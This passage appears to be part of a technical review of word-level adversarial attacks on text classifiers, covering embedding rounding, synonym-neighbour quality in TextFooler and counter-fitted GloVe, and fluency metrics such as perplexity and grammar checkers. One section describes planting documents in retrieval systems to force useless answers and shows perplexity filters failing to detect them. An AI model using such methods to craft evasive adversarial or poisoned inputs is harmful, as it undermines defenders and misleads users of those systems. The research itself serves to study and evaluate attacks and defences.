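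Their example, made with 100-dimensional GloVe embeddings, starts from a note about a patient named Maria Gonzalez at Riverside Clinic. After noise and rounding, the note reads "maria carvalho, full patient raised bottomland clinic, was diagnosed with evanston". Some words are intact, but others make no sense in context, such as "Evanston", a city, in place of "depression".

The examples that Feyisetan and colleagues printed look more gradual. "Hockey" became "stadiumarena" or "broomball" with heavy noise, and "nhl" or "hockeyroos" with light noise. But these are selected outputs for a few topic words. Asghar and colleagues counted outcomes over thousands of random words, so their count is better evidence of what usually happens.

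It is less clear how closely an attack follows this pattern, because a gradient isn't random noise and could point toward a suitable neighbour. There is no particular reason to expect that, though, because the attack calculates the gradient from the victim model's loss and not from the positions of other words. The spacing of the words is the same for random noise and for a gradient.

### Gaps and failed rounding in recent models

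In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with 30,522 tokens. They defined distance as the largest difference between two embeddings in any single number. The smallest distance was 0.030, the median was 0.106, and the middle 80% fell between 0.072 and 0.134.

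The perturbations in their tests changed each number by at most 0.001 to 0.002. That is 3% to 7% of the smallest gap, but the vector only has to pass the halfway point, so the comparison needs some care. If no number moves by more than ε, then d · g is at most ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and a token can change only if

ε > ‖g‖² / (2(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|))

BERT-tiny has 128 numbers per embedding. Since the largest difference between any two tokens' embeddings is at least 0.030, the right side can't fall below about 0.0024. The tested perturbations were therefore too small to change a single token under Euclidean rounding. The study was about perturbed vectors, not word substitutions, so this isn't a flaw, but its results can't be read as results about text.

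The smallest Euclidean distance between tokens in BERT-tiny is at most 0.030 × √128, or about 0.34. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) reports a far larger minimum, 1.86, in a model that generates text by moving vectors gradually toward token embeddings. Any perturbation shorter than half that distance, 0.93, would leave every token in that model unchanged.

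In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked whether perturbing a text's embeddings changed its tokens. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, on six tasks that included emotion detection and news summaries. They moved the embeddings along the gradient, limiting the total change to 0.1 per text, then looked up the nearest token for each vector. No tokens changed in any task.

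The average shift per token ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0075 across tasks. It was smallest in the two tasks of writing summaries or headlines for news articles, probably because the attack divided its budget among more tokens. Liu and colleagues measured nearness by cosine similarity, so the half-distance condition doesn't apply exactly. Even in the closest case, though, the original token's similarity was 0.07 higher than that of the next most similar token.

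Such perturbations can still greatly reduce a model's performance when applied as vectors. In a separate robustness test, gradient-based perturbations of the input embeddings cut one model's average score from 53.15 to 32.34. Liu and colleagues wanted perturbations for training, where they don't need to correspond to words. But for someone writing an adversarial text, a token change rate of zero means the result is identical to the original.

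Larger changes to a vector don't solve the problem by themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimized a vector that strongly affected a model's behaviour. When they replaced it with the nearest token, the effect disappeared, and the loss typically went back to its level before the optimization. They tried several remedies:

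- They added random noise during the optimization, so that the vector would tolerate some displacement. The optimization still worked with noise ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but the rounded token had no effect.
- They rounded the vector at regular intervals and then continued to optimize. The loss jumped at each rounding, and the jumps did not shrink over time.
- They chose the nearest token by other distance measures, including cosine similarity, and also after reducing the number of dimensions. None of these restored the effect.

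The failure of added noise is understandable because random noise, as with the privacy method, moves a vector very little in any one direction. A vector can therefore tolerate a lot of noise and still depend on a few directions that rounding alters. The vector in these tests was also free to move anywhere, whereas a word-level attack starts from a real word, so its rounding error can't exceed the length of the perturbation. The failure may therefore be more complete in these tests than in an ordinary word-level attack.

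### When there is a real text to recover

Rounding can be tested more strictly when a correct answer exists. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a user's prompt from a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. They first searched for input vectors that would produce the recorded activations, then turned those vectors into tokens. Their main test used airline reviews and Llama-65B, a large open model from 2023.

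They compared plain rounding with a context-aware method that works from left to right. At each position, this method considers the 10 nearest tokens and 10 likely next tokens from a language model. It appends each candidate to the tokens already recovered, runs the model on the result, and keeps the candidate whose activation best matches the recorded one. The table gives the share of tokens each method recovered correctly. The constraint in the second row kept the vectors close to real token embeddings during the search.

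| Search for the vectors | Nearest token | Context-aware recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With the constraint | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Even with the constraint, plain rounding got nearly half the tokens wrong, although a good sentence existed. Qu and colleagues note that punctuation marks and words like "of" are especially easy to confuse with other tokens because their meaning is weak. A wrong preposition adds little distance but can ruin a sentence. The better method also made such errors, changing "It was on a very clean Airbus" to "We was on a very clean Airbus" in one review.

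Two of these lessons should carry over to adversarial text. The nearest token is often not the best nearby choice, and a method can find a better one by testing several candidates in context. TextFooler already tests its candidates this way on the victim model.

The accuracy figures for prompt inversion don't apply to adversarial text. In prompt inversion, the recorded activations come from a sentence that a person wrote, so matching them more closely also tends to recover that person's grammar. An adversarial attack has no such sentence to recover. The attacker can check whether a candidate changes the label, but an ungrammatical word may pass that check as easily as a grammatical one, and there may be no fluent sentence near the perturbed vectors.

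## Why the nearest word may not fit the sentence

Rounding chooses each word separately, but whether a sentence reads well depends on how its words combine. For a text of n words, rounding finds the words w₁, …, wₙ that minimize the total

D = ‖e₁ + d₁ − e(w₁)‖ + … + ‖eₙ + dₙ − e(wₙ)‖

Each term contains only one of the new words, so the total is smallest when each term is smallest on its own. A language model, by contrast, rates the text as a whole. It gives the text the probability

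P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final word given all the words before it. A text can have the lowest possible D and still be very improbable. A word's original neighbours do affect its perturbation, since the victim model processes the whole text before the attack computes the gradient. But the gradient tracks the victim model's loss, which does not measure grammar.

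### Two acceptable changes that clash

Most English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so "The film seemed slow" stays grammatical when "film" becomes "films". It also stays grammatical when "seemed" becomes "seems". Making both changes gives "The films seems slow", which is ungrammatical.

In this invented example, the perturbed vector for the second word lies 0.6 from "film" and 0.4 from "films", and the one for the third word lies 0.5 from "seemed" and 0.3 from "seems". After "The", a language model gives "film" a probability of 0.01 and "films" 0.004. After "The film", it gives "seemed" 0.02 and "seems" 0.03. After "The films", it gives "seemed" 0.02 and "seems" only 0.0001. The table shows the sum of the two distances and the product of the two probabilities for each pair of words.

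| Text | Total distance | Probability of the two words |
|---|---|---|
| The film seemed slow | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| The films seemed slow | 0.9 | 0.00008 |
| The film seems slow | 0.9 | 0.0003 |
| The films seems slow | 0.7 | 0.0000004 |

Rounding picks the last row, the only ungrammatical sentence of the four.

Better embeddings would not remove this problem. Switching to "films" lowers the total distance by 0.2 whichever verb follows, and switching to "seems" lowers it by 0.2 whichever subject comes before, so the two changes together always lower it by 0.4. Under any rule that adds up one score per position, two changes that each score well must also score well together. A sentence's probability, however, can depend on how the words combine. "Films" multiplies the original probability by 0.4 and "seems" multiplies it by 1.5, so if the effects were independent, the probability in the last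 row would be 0.00012, but it is 300 times lower.

Real output from Gao and Oates shows a similar dependence. They replaced "the" with "a" and produced "A bears sniffed". "The" goes with singular and plural nouns, but "a" goes only with singular ones, so the same replacement would have been harmless before "bear". In another of their examples, "a book" became "the book", which caused no disagreement.

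Sometimes replacing one word means changing another. *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) gives the example "with an increase in", where "hike" and "boost" could replace "increase" but clash with "an". An attack that used either word would also have to change "an" to "a". Rounding makes that change only if the perturbed vector for "an" happens to end up closest to "a".

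Some research on defences defines attacks so that each word can be replaced independently of the others. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word its own set of substitutes and trained classifiers that provably keep their answer under every combination of them. The film reviews in their data each have a median of 10³¹ possible versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. *SAFER* (2020), which also certifies classifiers, states that all such combinations are expected to mean the same thing to human readers.

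Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses a language model to reject replacements that make the text much less probable. That attack checks each replacement against the text as altered so far, so one change can permit or rule out another. Jia and colleagues found the resulting set of texts hard to define, so they let each position vary independently. Two replacements, such as "films" and "seems", can therefore pass the check separately but produce the ungrammatical "the films seems" together. These extra ungrammatical versions do little harm to a robustness guarantee as long as the correct label stays the same, because a classifier that withstands all versions also withstands the grammatical ones. An attacker who needs a readable text, however, must exclude them.

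### What a short distance means

Even a single replacement can fail, because words that are close in an embedding are not necessarily synonyms. Static embeddings such as GloVe give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Training places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and words can share contexts without sharing a meaning.

A word's near neighbours can include its opposite, because pairs like "east" and "west", or "expensive" and "inexpensive", appear in almost the same contexts. Other neighbours belong to the same topic. *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation* (2014) found "student" and "college" among the neighbours of "teacher" in embeddings trained on a single language, whereas embeddings from translation systems gave "professor" and "instructor". *Getting Synonym Candidates from Raw Data in the English Lexical Substitution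 Task* (McCarthy, Keller and Navigli, 2010) derived a thesaurus from word contexts in which the closest word to "film" was "video", followed by "movie".

A word's nearest neighbours also depend on which contexts the training counts. Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, compared the neighbours of "color" in two sets of embeddings trained on Wikipedia. One set used grammatical relations as contexts and gave "colour", "colors", "coloration" and "hue". The other, fastText, also uses the letters inside words, and its list included "$color", "color#ff" and "barcolor". *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) listed neighbours of "bank" for its use in compound nouns. One model ranked "insurance" and "mortgage" first. Another ranked "mortgage" first, followed by "gate", "booking", "wire"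 and "KGB".

Rogers and colleagues also took 908 ordinary English words and used dictionaries to help classify the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each. In three common types of embedding, fewer than 0.5% of the neighbours were synonyms, while 27% to 30% were proper nouns and 10% to 14% were misspellings. The share of synonyms was bound to be low because no word has anywhere near 1,000 of them, and it still amounts to about four per word. The names and misspellings help explain replacements like "TahitiNut".

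To keep a sentence grammatical, the new word usually needs at least the same part of speech as the old one. Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, measured how often near neighbours meet this requirement. They trained fastText embeddings on Wikipedia and varied the context window, the number of words on each side that count as context. For each of more than 10,000 nouns, adjectives and verbs, they inspected up to ten near neighbours. The table shows the share with the same part of speech as the original word; the ranges cover two training algorithms.

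| Original word | Window of 1 word | Window of 15 words |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 78–79% | 66–70% |
| Adjective | 66–72% | 39–48% |
| Verb | 51–55% | 41% |

With the wide window, most neighbours of a verb were not verbs, plausibly because the words right next to a verb depend heavily on grammar, while words ten places away mainly reflect the topic. Yet for one of the algorithms, the wide window gave better results on most standard tests of word similarity, by 24% on one well-known test. Choosing embeddings by their similarity scores may therefore produce neighbours that are less grammatical. Even a neighbour with the same part of speech may not fit the sentence, since "film" and "films" are both nouns but are not always interchangeable.

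### Counter-fitting

TextFooler and several other attacks avoid some of these neighbours by using counter-fitted embeddings. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, start from a finished set of vectors and adjust it with lists of synonyms and antonyms. They define the distance between two words as

dist(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w)

and write dist′ for the distance after the adjustment. The procedure minimizes the sum of three penalties:

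- **Antonyms**: Σ max(0, 1 − dist′(u, w)) over all listed antonym pairs. The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles.
- **Synonyms**: Σ dist′(u, w) over all listed synonym pairs. The penalty disappears only when the two vectors point the same way.
- **Preservation**: Σ max(0, dist′(u, w) − dist(u, w)) over pairs that were close to begin with. This penalizes old neighbours for moving apart.

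Counter-fitting used lists of 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. It was tested on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The score measures how well the distances between words reproduce the human ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. Counter-fitting raised the score of GloVe from 0.41 to 0.58 and that of a stronger set of vectors from 0.69 to 0.74, while the average human rater scored 0.78. The benefit extended beyond the lists, since five of eight serious errors that the method corrected involved pairs on neither list.

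Mrkšić and colleagues print the neighbours of three words in GloVe before and after the adjustment:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

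Removing the opposites brings the replacements closer in meaning, but the grammar is, if anything, worse. "They drove west" has the wrong meaning but is grammatical, unlike "they drove eastern", which has roughly the right meaning. "The hotel was afford" fails in the same way as "they drove eastern". Three words are too few to establish a general effect, but there is reason to expect one, because opposites usually fit the same place in a sentence and removing them leaves fewer grammatically safe replacements.

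None of the three penalties concerns grammar. If "film" and "films" start out as close neighbours, the preservation penalty discourages moving them apart. The method also doesn't distinguish between word senses. Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed, and each word has a single vector for all its senses. They designed the vectors for judging similarity of meaning and for tracking what users of a dialogue system want, such as a cheap restaurant, not for fitting words into sentences.

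### What the 30 nearest neighbours contain

Jin and colleagues use the word "synonyms" for the 50 neighbours that TextFooler collects. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether neighbours of this kind really are synonyms. They used existing texts that TextFooler had produced from 7,600 short news items to mislead a BERT classifier. For each word the attack had replaced, they looked up the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe.

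They then sorted these neighbours with WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense and lists the synonyms for each sense. A program first guessed the sense of the original word in its sentence. A neighbour counted as a right-sense synonym if WordNet listed it under that sense, and as a wrong-sense synonym if WordNet listed it only under another. "Recommend" illustrates the difference. In "I highly recommend it", the word means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is the listed synonym. "Urge" belongs to a different sense of "recommend", and "I highly urge it" doesn't work. Chiang and Lee had separate groups for antonyms and for word forms, meaning inflected or derived forms such as "recommends" and "recommendation". These are the averages:

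| Type of neighbour | Average number among 30 |
|---|---|
| Right-sense synonym | 0.22 |
| Wrong-sense synonym | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Inflected or derived form | 1.55 |
| Other | 27.22 |

On average, then, an attack would have to go through the lists for four or five words to find one synonym with the right sense. Word forms were seven times as common as these synonyms.

One headline in the collection reads "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The neighbours of "private" included "confidentiality", "undercover" and "soldier". Those of "sets" included "defines" and "establishes", but also "betting", "gambling" and "toys", which relate to other uses of "set" or to games. The list for "team" included "squad", which would have fitted well, along with "equipments", "computers" and "remit". TextFooler took all its replacements for these words from the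 lists, and its version begins "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

A word's list of nearest neighbours is the same wherever the word appears. "Sets" has the same neighbours in a headline about a rocket as in an advertisement for chess sets. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) criticises earlier attacks for this and takes its candidates from a masked language model that uses the sentence as context.

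Synonyms taken from a dictionary can also fail to fit the context if the attack ignores word senses. Chiang and Lee examined PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements directly from WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense the sentence required, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Their appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same attack and victim model, without explaining the difference.

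### Why a similarity threshold doesn't remove the bad ones

Many attacks accept a neighbour only if its cosine similarity to the original word is above a threshold. This helps if good replacements are more similar to the original than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested that assumption on the same news texts and embeddings. They mixed synonyms that had the right sense with one other type of word at a time and used the similarity score to tell the two apart.

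A stricter threshold accepts fewer words. At each threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all right-sense synonyms that are accepted. The area under the curve of precision against recall summarizes the result across all thresholds. An area of 1 means perfect separation. Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the value for random guessing, which is correct if the two types are equally numerous.

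| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The result for antonyms is nearly perfect, but it was almost guaranteed because counter-fitting pushed WordNet's antonyms apart and Chiang and Lee also took their antonyms from WordNet. Random words are also easy to exclude, but they seldom appear among the near neighbours that an attack searches.

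The similarity threshold is poor at catching the mistakes that occur among near neighbours. It detects wrong-sense synonyms only slightly better than guessing, because a comparison of two fixed vectors cannot account for the sense the sentence needs. It does worse than guessing on other forms of the original word, which tend to be more similar to that word than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold can therefore discard good synonyms and keep these word forms.

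Finished attacks show the same pattern. In TextFooler's texts, 5.0% of the replacements were other forms of the original word. The share was 43.2% in TextFooler-Adj, a stricter version by Morris and colleagues that requires a word similarity of at least 0.9. One of its texts changes "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". TextFooler-Adj also checks sentence similarity and grammar, so the higher word-similarity threshold may not be the only cause. However, Chiang and Lee found that both checks also miss many bad replacements.

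### The attack picks the neighbours that mislead

The figures so far describe typical neighbours, but an attack keeps only those that mislead the victim model. A classifier learns mostly from normal text, so odd words probably mislead it more often than suitable ones do. If so, the words in the final text will fit their sentences less well than the typical neighbour does.

Suppose that 25 of 30 candidate words fit the sentence and 5 do not, and that a fitting word changes the label 2% of the time and an unfitting one 20%. On average, 0.5 fitting words and 1 unfitting word will change the label. Unfitting words then make up two thirds of the successful candidates, although they are only a sixth of the list.

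TextFooler's selection rule partly helps avoid replacements that don't fit the sentence. If several candidates change the label, Jin and colleagues' algorithm picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it chooses among the candidates that pass its filters based only on the victim model's confidence in the original label. TextFooler changed about nine words per news item on average, and it stops once the label changes, so it must have chosen most of its replacements by confidence alone.

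Chiang and Lee's counts allow a rough test. If selection strongly favoured one type of word, the final texts should contain more of it than the lists of neighbours do.

| Type of word | Among the 30 neighbours | In TextFooler's final texts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-sense synonym | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong-sense synonym | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Inflected or derived form | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Other | 90.7% | 90.9% |

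The two columns are almost identical, so they show no sign of selection between these types. Selection could still happen inside the "other" group, which holds nine tenths of the words and includes both reasonable choices and "Orn", a neighbour of "on". The table also suggests that TextFooler's filters hardly changed the mixture, but the version that Chiang and Lee describe was fairly lenient. It accepted a word similarity of 0.5, where Jin and colleagues had used 0.7, and it allowed nouns to replace verbs.

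Attacks that round a perturbed vector to the nearest word also select for higher loss, even though they don't test several neighbours. The perturbation shifts the vector in a direction that raises the loss, which makes words in that direction more likely to be chosen whether or not they fit the sentence.

### Is WordNet a fair standard?

Chiang and Lee regard most of the 27.22 "other" neighbours as unusable, arguing that a word that isn't even a synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. They didn't ask people to judge these words, and a study of human choices gives some reason to doubt their view.

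Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014), in *What Substitutes Tell Us*, showed people more than 15,000 words in their original sentences, taken from news and fiction, and asked for substitutes that would not change the meaning. Usually six people worked on each word. Only 9.4% of the substitutes were WordNet synonyms of the original in any sense. Another 20% or so were more general or more specific terms, and 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original word. Kremer and colleagues checked the substitutes for ten words by hand and judged only 38 of 1,398 to be wrong, so most of that last group were not mistakes.

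Many of the unlisted substitutes were specific to the sentence they appeared in. For "charge", meaning a person in someone's care, the substitute was "protégé" in one passage and "underling" in another. Under Chiang and Lee's method, both might well count as "other".

Of the neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe, 4.1% were synonyms in some sense, compared with 9.4% of the substitutes that people chose. This gap is much smaller than one would expect from "0.22 out of 30". Many words have only one or two synonyms for a given sense, so even an ideal list of 30 would score low. The GloVe count may also be too low, because Chiang and Lee describe reducing BERT's suggestions to their basic forms, so that "defines" could match a listed "define", but mention no such step for the GloVe lists. Mistakes by the program that guessed the senses would move words between the right-sense and wrong-sense groups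 but leave the total of 1.23 unchanged.

WordNet can also include synonyms that don't fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that even a synonym with the right sense may not go with the words around it. The main point of *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) is that a substitute should suit the context and keep the sentence grammatical, and that being a synonym doesn't guarantee either. Lists written by people are also open to question. Vladika et al. asked 21 colleagues to choose among substitutes from Kremer et al.'s human-written collection and from two automatic methods. The respondents picked the human substitutes 33% of the time and those from the better automatic method 44% of the time.

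The count of 27.22 doesn't show that nine tenths of the neighbours are bad. The printed lists are stronger evidence of bad neighbours, because in a sentence about a private spaceflight team, "Confidentiality" doesn't work as an adjective and "Equipments" doesn't work as a word for a competitor. The threshold results also depend less on the "other" group, because they compare only types that WordNet defines.

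### When the nearest word would be good enough

Choosing the nearest word at each position is certain to give a legible sentence if two conditions hold:

1. Each new word fits the original sentence when it is the only change.
2. The new words still fit when they appear together.

If an attack changes only one word, the sentence is legible exactly when the first condition holds. With several changes, a sentence can occasionally break the first condition and still be legible. Starting from "an increase", changing only the noun gives "an hike" and changing only the article gives "a increase", which are both wrong, but changing both gives "a hike", which is right. Rounding can find such a pair only by chance.

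Whether a word fits depends on what the attacker needs. If the sentence only has to be grammatical, "west" can replace "east". If it also has to keep its meaning, the nearest word must have the right part of speech, form and sense. A static embedding combines these into one distance, so closeness in one respect can offset a mismatch in another. "Films" closely matches "film" in meaning and topic, so it is a near neighbour even where the sentence needs a singular.

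The more words an attack changes, the less likely the whole text is to stay legible. Suppose that each replacement has a 90% chance of fitting, independently of the others, and that words that fit never clash with each other. An attack that changes nine words, as TextFooler did in an average news item, would produce a fully legible text 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time. If the chance per word were 50%, about one text in 500 would be fully legible.

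## Automatic measures of fluency and their errors

An attack experiment can produce thousands of altered texts, more than anyone will read, so researchers score most of them with programs. Four kinds of score are meant to measure fluency. Researchers usually report a fifth, sentence similarity, alongside them, although it concerns meaning.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
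| Perplexity | One text | A number from 1 upwards; lower means more predictable |
| Increase in grammar errors | The original and the altered text | The difference between the two error counts |
| Acceptability classifier | One sentence | The probability that the sentence is acceptable |
| Rating by a language model | A text and written instructions | A score on whatever scale the instructions set |
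| Sentence similarity | The original and the altered text | A cosine similarity, 1 at most |

### Perplexity

Perplexity comes from a language model that reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. This scoring model is normally separate from the victim model. For a text of m tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ,

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ) / m)

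Perplexity can also be written as 1 / (p₁ · … · pₘ)^(1/m). If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, the same as for a uniform choice among ten tokens at each position.

If four tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 1000^(1/4), or about 5.6. If an attack replaces the third token with one whose probability is 0.001, which is 250 times lower, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 22.4.

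Dividing one token's probability by k multiplies the perplexity of an m-token text by k^(1/m), so an equally wrong word raises perplexity less in a longer text. With k = 250, perplexity is multiplied by about 4 in a four-token text, but rises by only about 15% in a 40-token text and under 3% in a 200-token review.

Perplexity rises more clearly when an attack changes many words. Nine such replacements in a 40-token text, roughly TextFooler's rate on news items, would multiply perplexity by about 3.5. The real increase could be larger, because a strange word can also make the words after it harder to predict.

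A high score doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. A token may be improbable because it breaks a grammar rule, is a rare word or a name, or is part of a surprising fact. "The lift was unsoiled" could easily score worse than "The lift were clean", although only the second is ungrammatical.

### Good texts with bad scores

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large (2019) to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as "good" or "featured". They expected fairly stable scores, since all the texts were well written. The average was 412, with a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few extreme texts must have dominated the average. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and perplexity fell as length increased.

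One of their examples splits a passage about the emperor Nero into its two sentences. The first has a perplexity of 77.3 and the second 187.9, but the whole passage has a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either sentence. If the first sentence didn't help predict the second, the figure for the passage would be about 107. The first sentence introduces Nero and his popularity, which makes the second much easier to predict. In context, the second sentence's perplexity works out to about 40.

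A short text gives a language model little context for predicting each word. *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses perplexity to find false statements in a model's answers, excludes up to five tokens at the start of each question from its calibration because the first few often have high perplexity. In a short text, those tokens make up a large part of the average.

Punctuation also has a large effect on perplexity. When Wang and colleagues deleted the last punctuation mark of each text, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280, although most readers would hardly care. A word-level attack that also replaces punctuation marks can cause such a rise by accident.

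Repetition has the opposite effect. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text once cut average perplexity from 412 to 36, and perplexity rose in only 2.4% of the texts. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating longer texts, still uses GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity, but interprets it alongside a measure of vocabulary diversity and the share of repeated four-word sequences. Swapping single words seldom repeats a phrase, so this error matters more for attacks that add or rewrite whole passages.

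### Scores from different models and tokenizers

Perplexities from two scoring models are not generally comparable. *Ask a Local* attributes this to differences in the models' tokenization, architecture and training data. It partly corrects for them by rescaling each model's scores, using the mean and standard deviation on text that should be normal for all the models.

The way a tokenizer splits a text into tokens can change the text's perplexity even if the probability of the whole text stays the same. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total probability of 0.001. If one tokenizer splits the sentence into four tokens, the perplexity is 5.6. If the other splits it into eight, the perplexity is 2.4.

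Perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide bad replacements because tokenizers tend to split unfamiliar words into pieces. Suppose a four-token sentence has a perplexity of 22.4, and the bad word is a single token with a probability of 0.001. If the tokenizer instead splits that word into three pieces, the first might still have a probability of 0.001, but the other two could have 0.9 each because they merely complete the word. The perplexity would then be 8.2, though the sentence is no easier to read.

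A common alternative is bits per byte, which divides by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens:

BPB = −log₂ P(text) / (number of bytes)

Both models in the example above would get the same score on this measure. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of how to build tokenizers, calls it directly comparable across tokenizers for this reason. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, disagree. They consider a model that has learned nothing and gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its perplexity is V, so a smaller vocabulary looks better. In bits per byte, its score is

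BPB = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, bits per byte was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000, while the best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. The metric therefore favors some tokenizers before the model has learned anything.

This objection matters much less when one model scores both the original and the altered text, because the tokenizer is the same. Dividing by bytes also reduces the benefit a strange word gets from splitting into many tokens. Comparing each altered text with its own original removes most of the effect of length, since a word-level attack leaves the length nearly unchanged. If one paper reports an average perplexity of 60 and another reports 90, but they use different scorers or different texts, readers cannot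 tell from those figures which attack produces better English.

### Perplexity as a means of detection

If odd words raise perplexity, a defender could reject every text above some perplexity threshold. The usual summary of such a filter is the area under its ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of natural texts wrongly rejected. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen natural one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means the attacked texts tend to have lower perplexity than the natural ones.

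In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on an attack against systems that look up documents before answering a question. The attack plants a document that leads the system to give a fluent but useless answer. The researchers scored natural and planted documents with Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023.

| Questions | Mean perplexity, natural | Mean perplexity, attacked | Area under the curve |
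|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Natural Questions) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| Combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The filter performed close to chance on general knowledge and was moderately useful on HotpotQA, though Zhang and colleagues note that a practical threshold there would reject many legitimate documents. On finance, it tended to rate legitimate documents as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Rejecting the most predictable documents instead would raise the area to 0.803 on finance but lower it to 0.240 on HotpotQA, so a defender would need to know in advance which rule to use.

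Mean perplexity is a poor guide to these results. On HotpotQA the means are almost equal, yet the attacked document had the higher perplexity in about 76% of pairs. A few natural documents with very high scores can raise the mean without affecting many pairs. For general knowledge, the standard deviation was 101.1 for the natural documents and 2.1 for the attacked ones, which explains how the natural mean could be more than twice as high while the filter barely worked.

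A language model wrote the planted documents, and such prose is usually predictable, whereas swapped words normally make a natural text less predictable. The results therefore don't measure how well perplexity exposes word swaps, but they do show how widely natural texts vary, which also makes swaps harder to detect. The natural finance documents had an average perplexity of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9. In a 40-token text with that average perplexity, the single bad word from the earlier example would add only about 3 points. A researcher who has the original can see that increase, but a filter that receives only the altered text can't distinguish it from ordinary variation.

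### Grammar checkers

LanguageTool is an open-source program that flags spelling and grammar mistakes. Because genuine texts also trigger warnings, researchers measure an attack's damage by subtracting the number of errors the program finds in the original from the number it finds in the altered text. In a test collection of about 7,600 news items, Chiang and Lee found 1,039 in which LanguageTool reported no error. It therefore seems to have flagged something in most of the others, perhaps because news items contain names, agency tags and stray formatting codes.

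They used those 1,039 items to test whether the program would notice errors that they put in deliberately. A script changed the verbs by three rules:

- A third-person singular present form became the base form, so "misses" became "miss".
- A past-tense form became an "-ing" form, so "won" became "winning".
- Any other verb form became third-person singular present, so "hire" became "hires".

The script changed 4.37 verbs per item on average, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors. Even if each reported error were for a different changed verb, LanguageTool would have caught only about 22% of the changed verbs. It did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers" or, later in the same item, "the computes giant plans to has its biggest headcount".

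The count of 4.37 may slightly overstate the number of real errors. In one item, the script changed "set a world record" to "sets a world record", which is acceptable by itself in a news report. But a few such cases can't account for a gap of more than three verbs per item.

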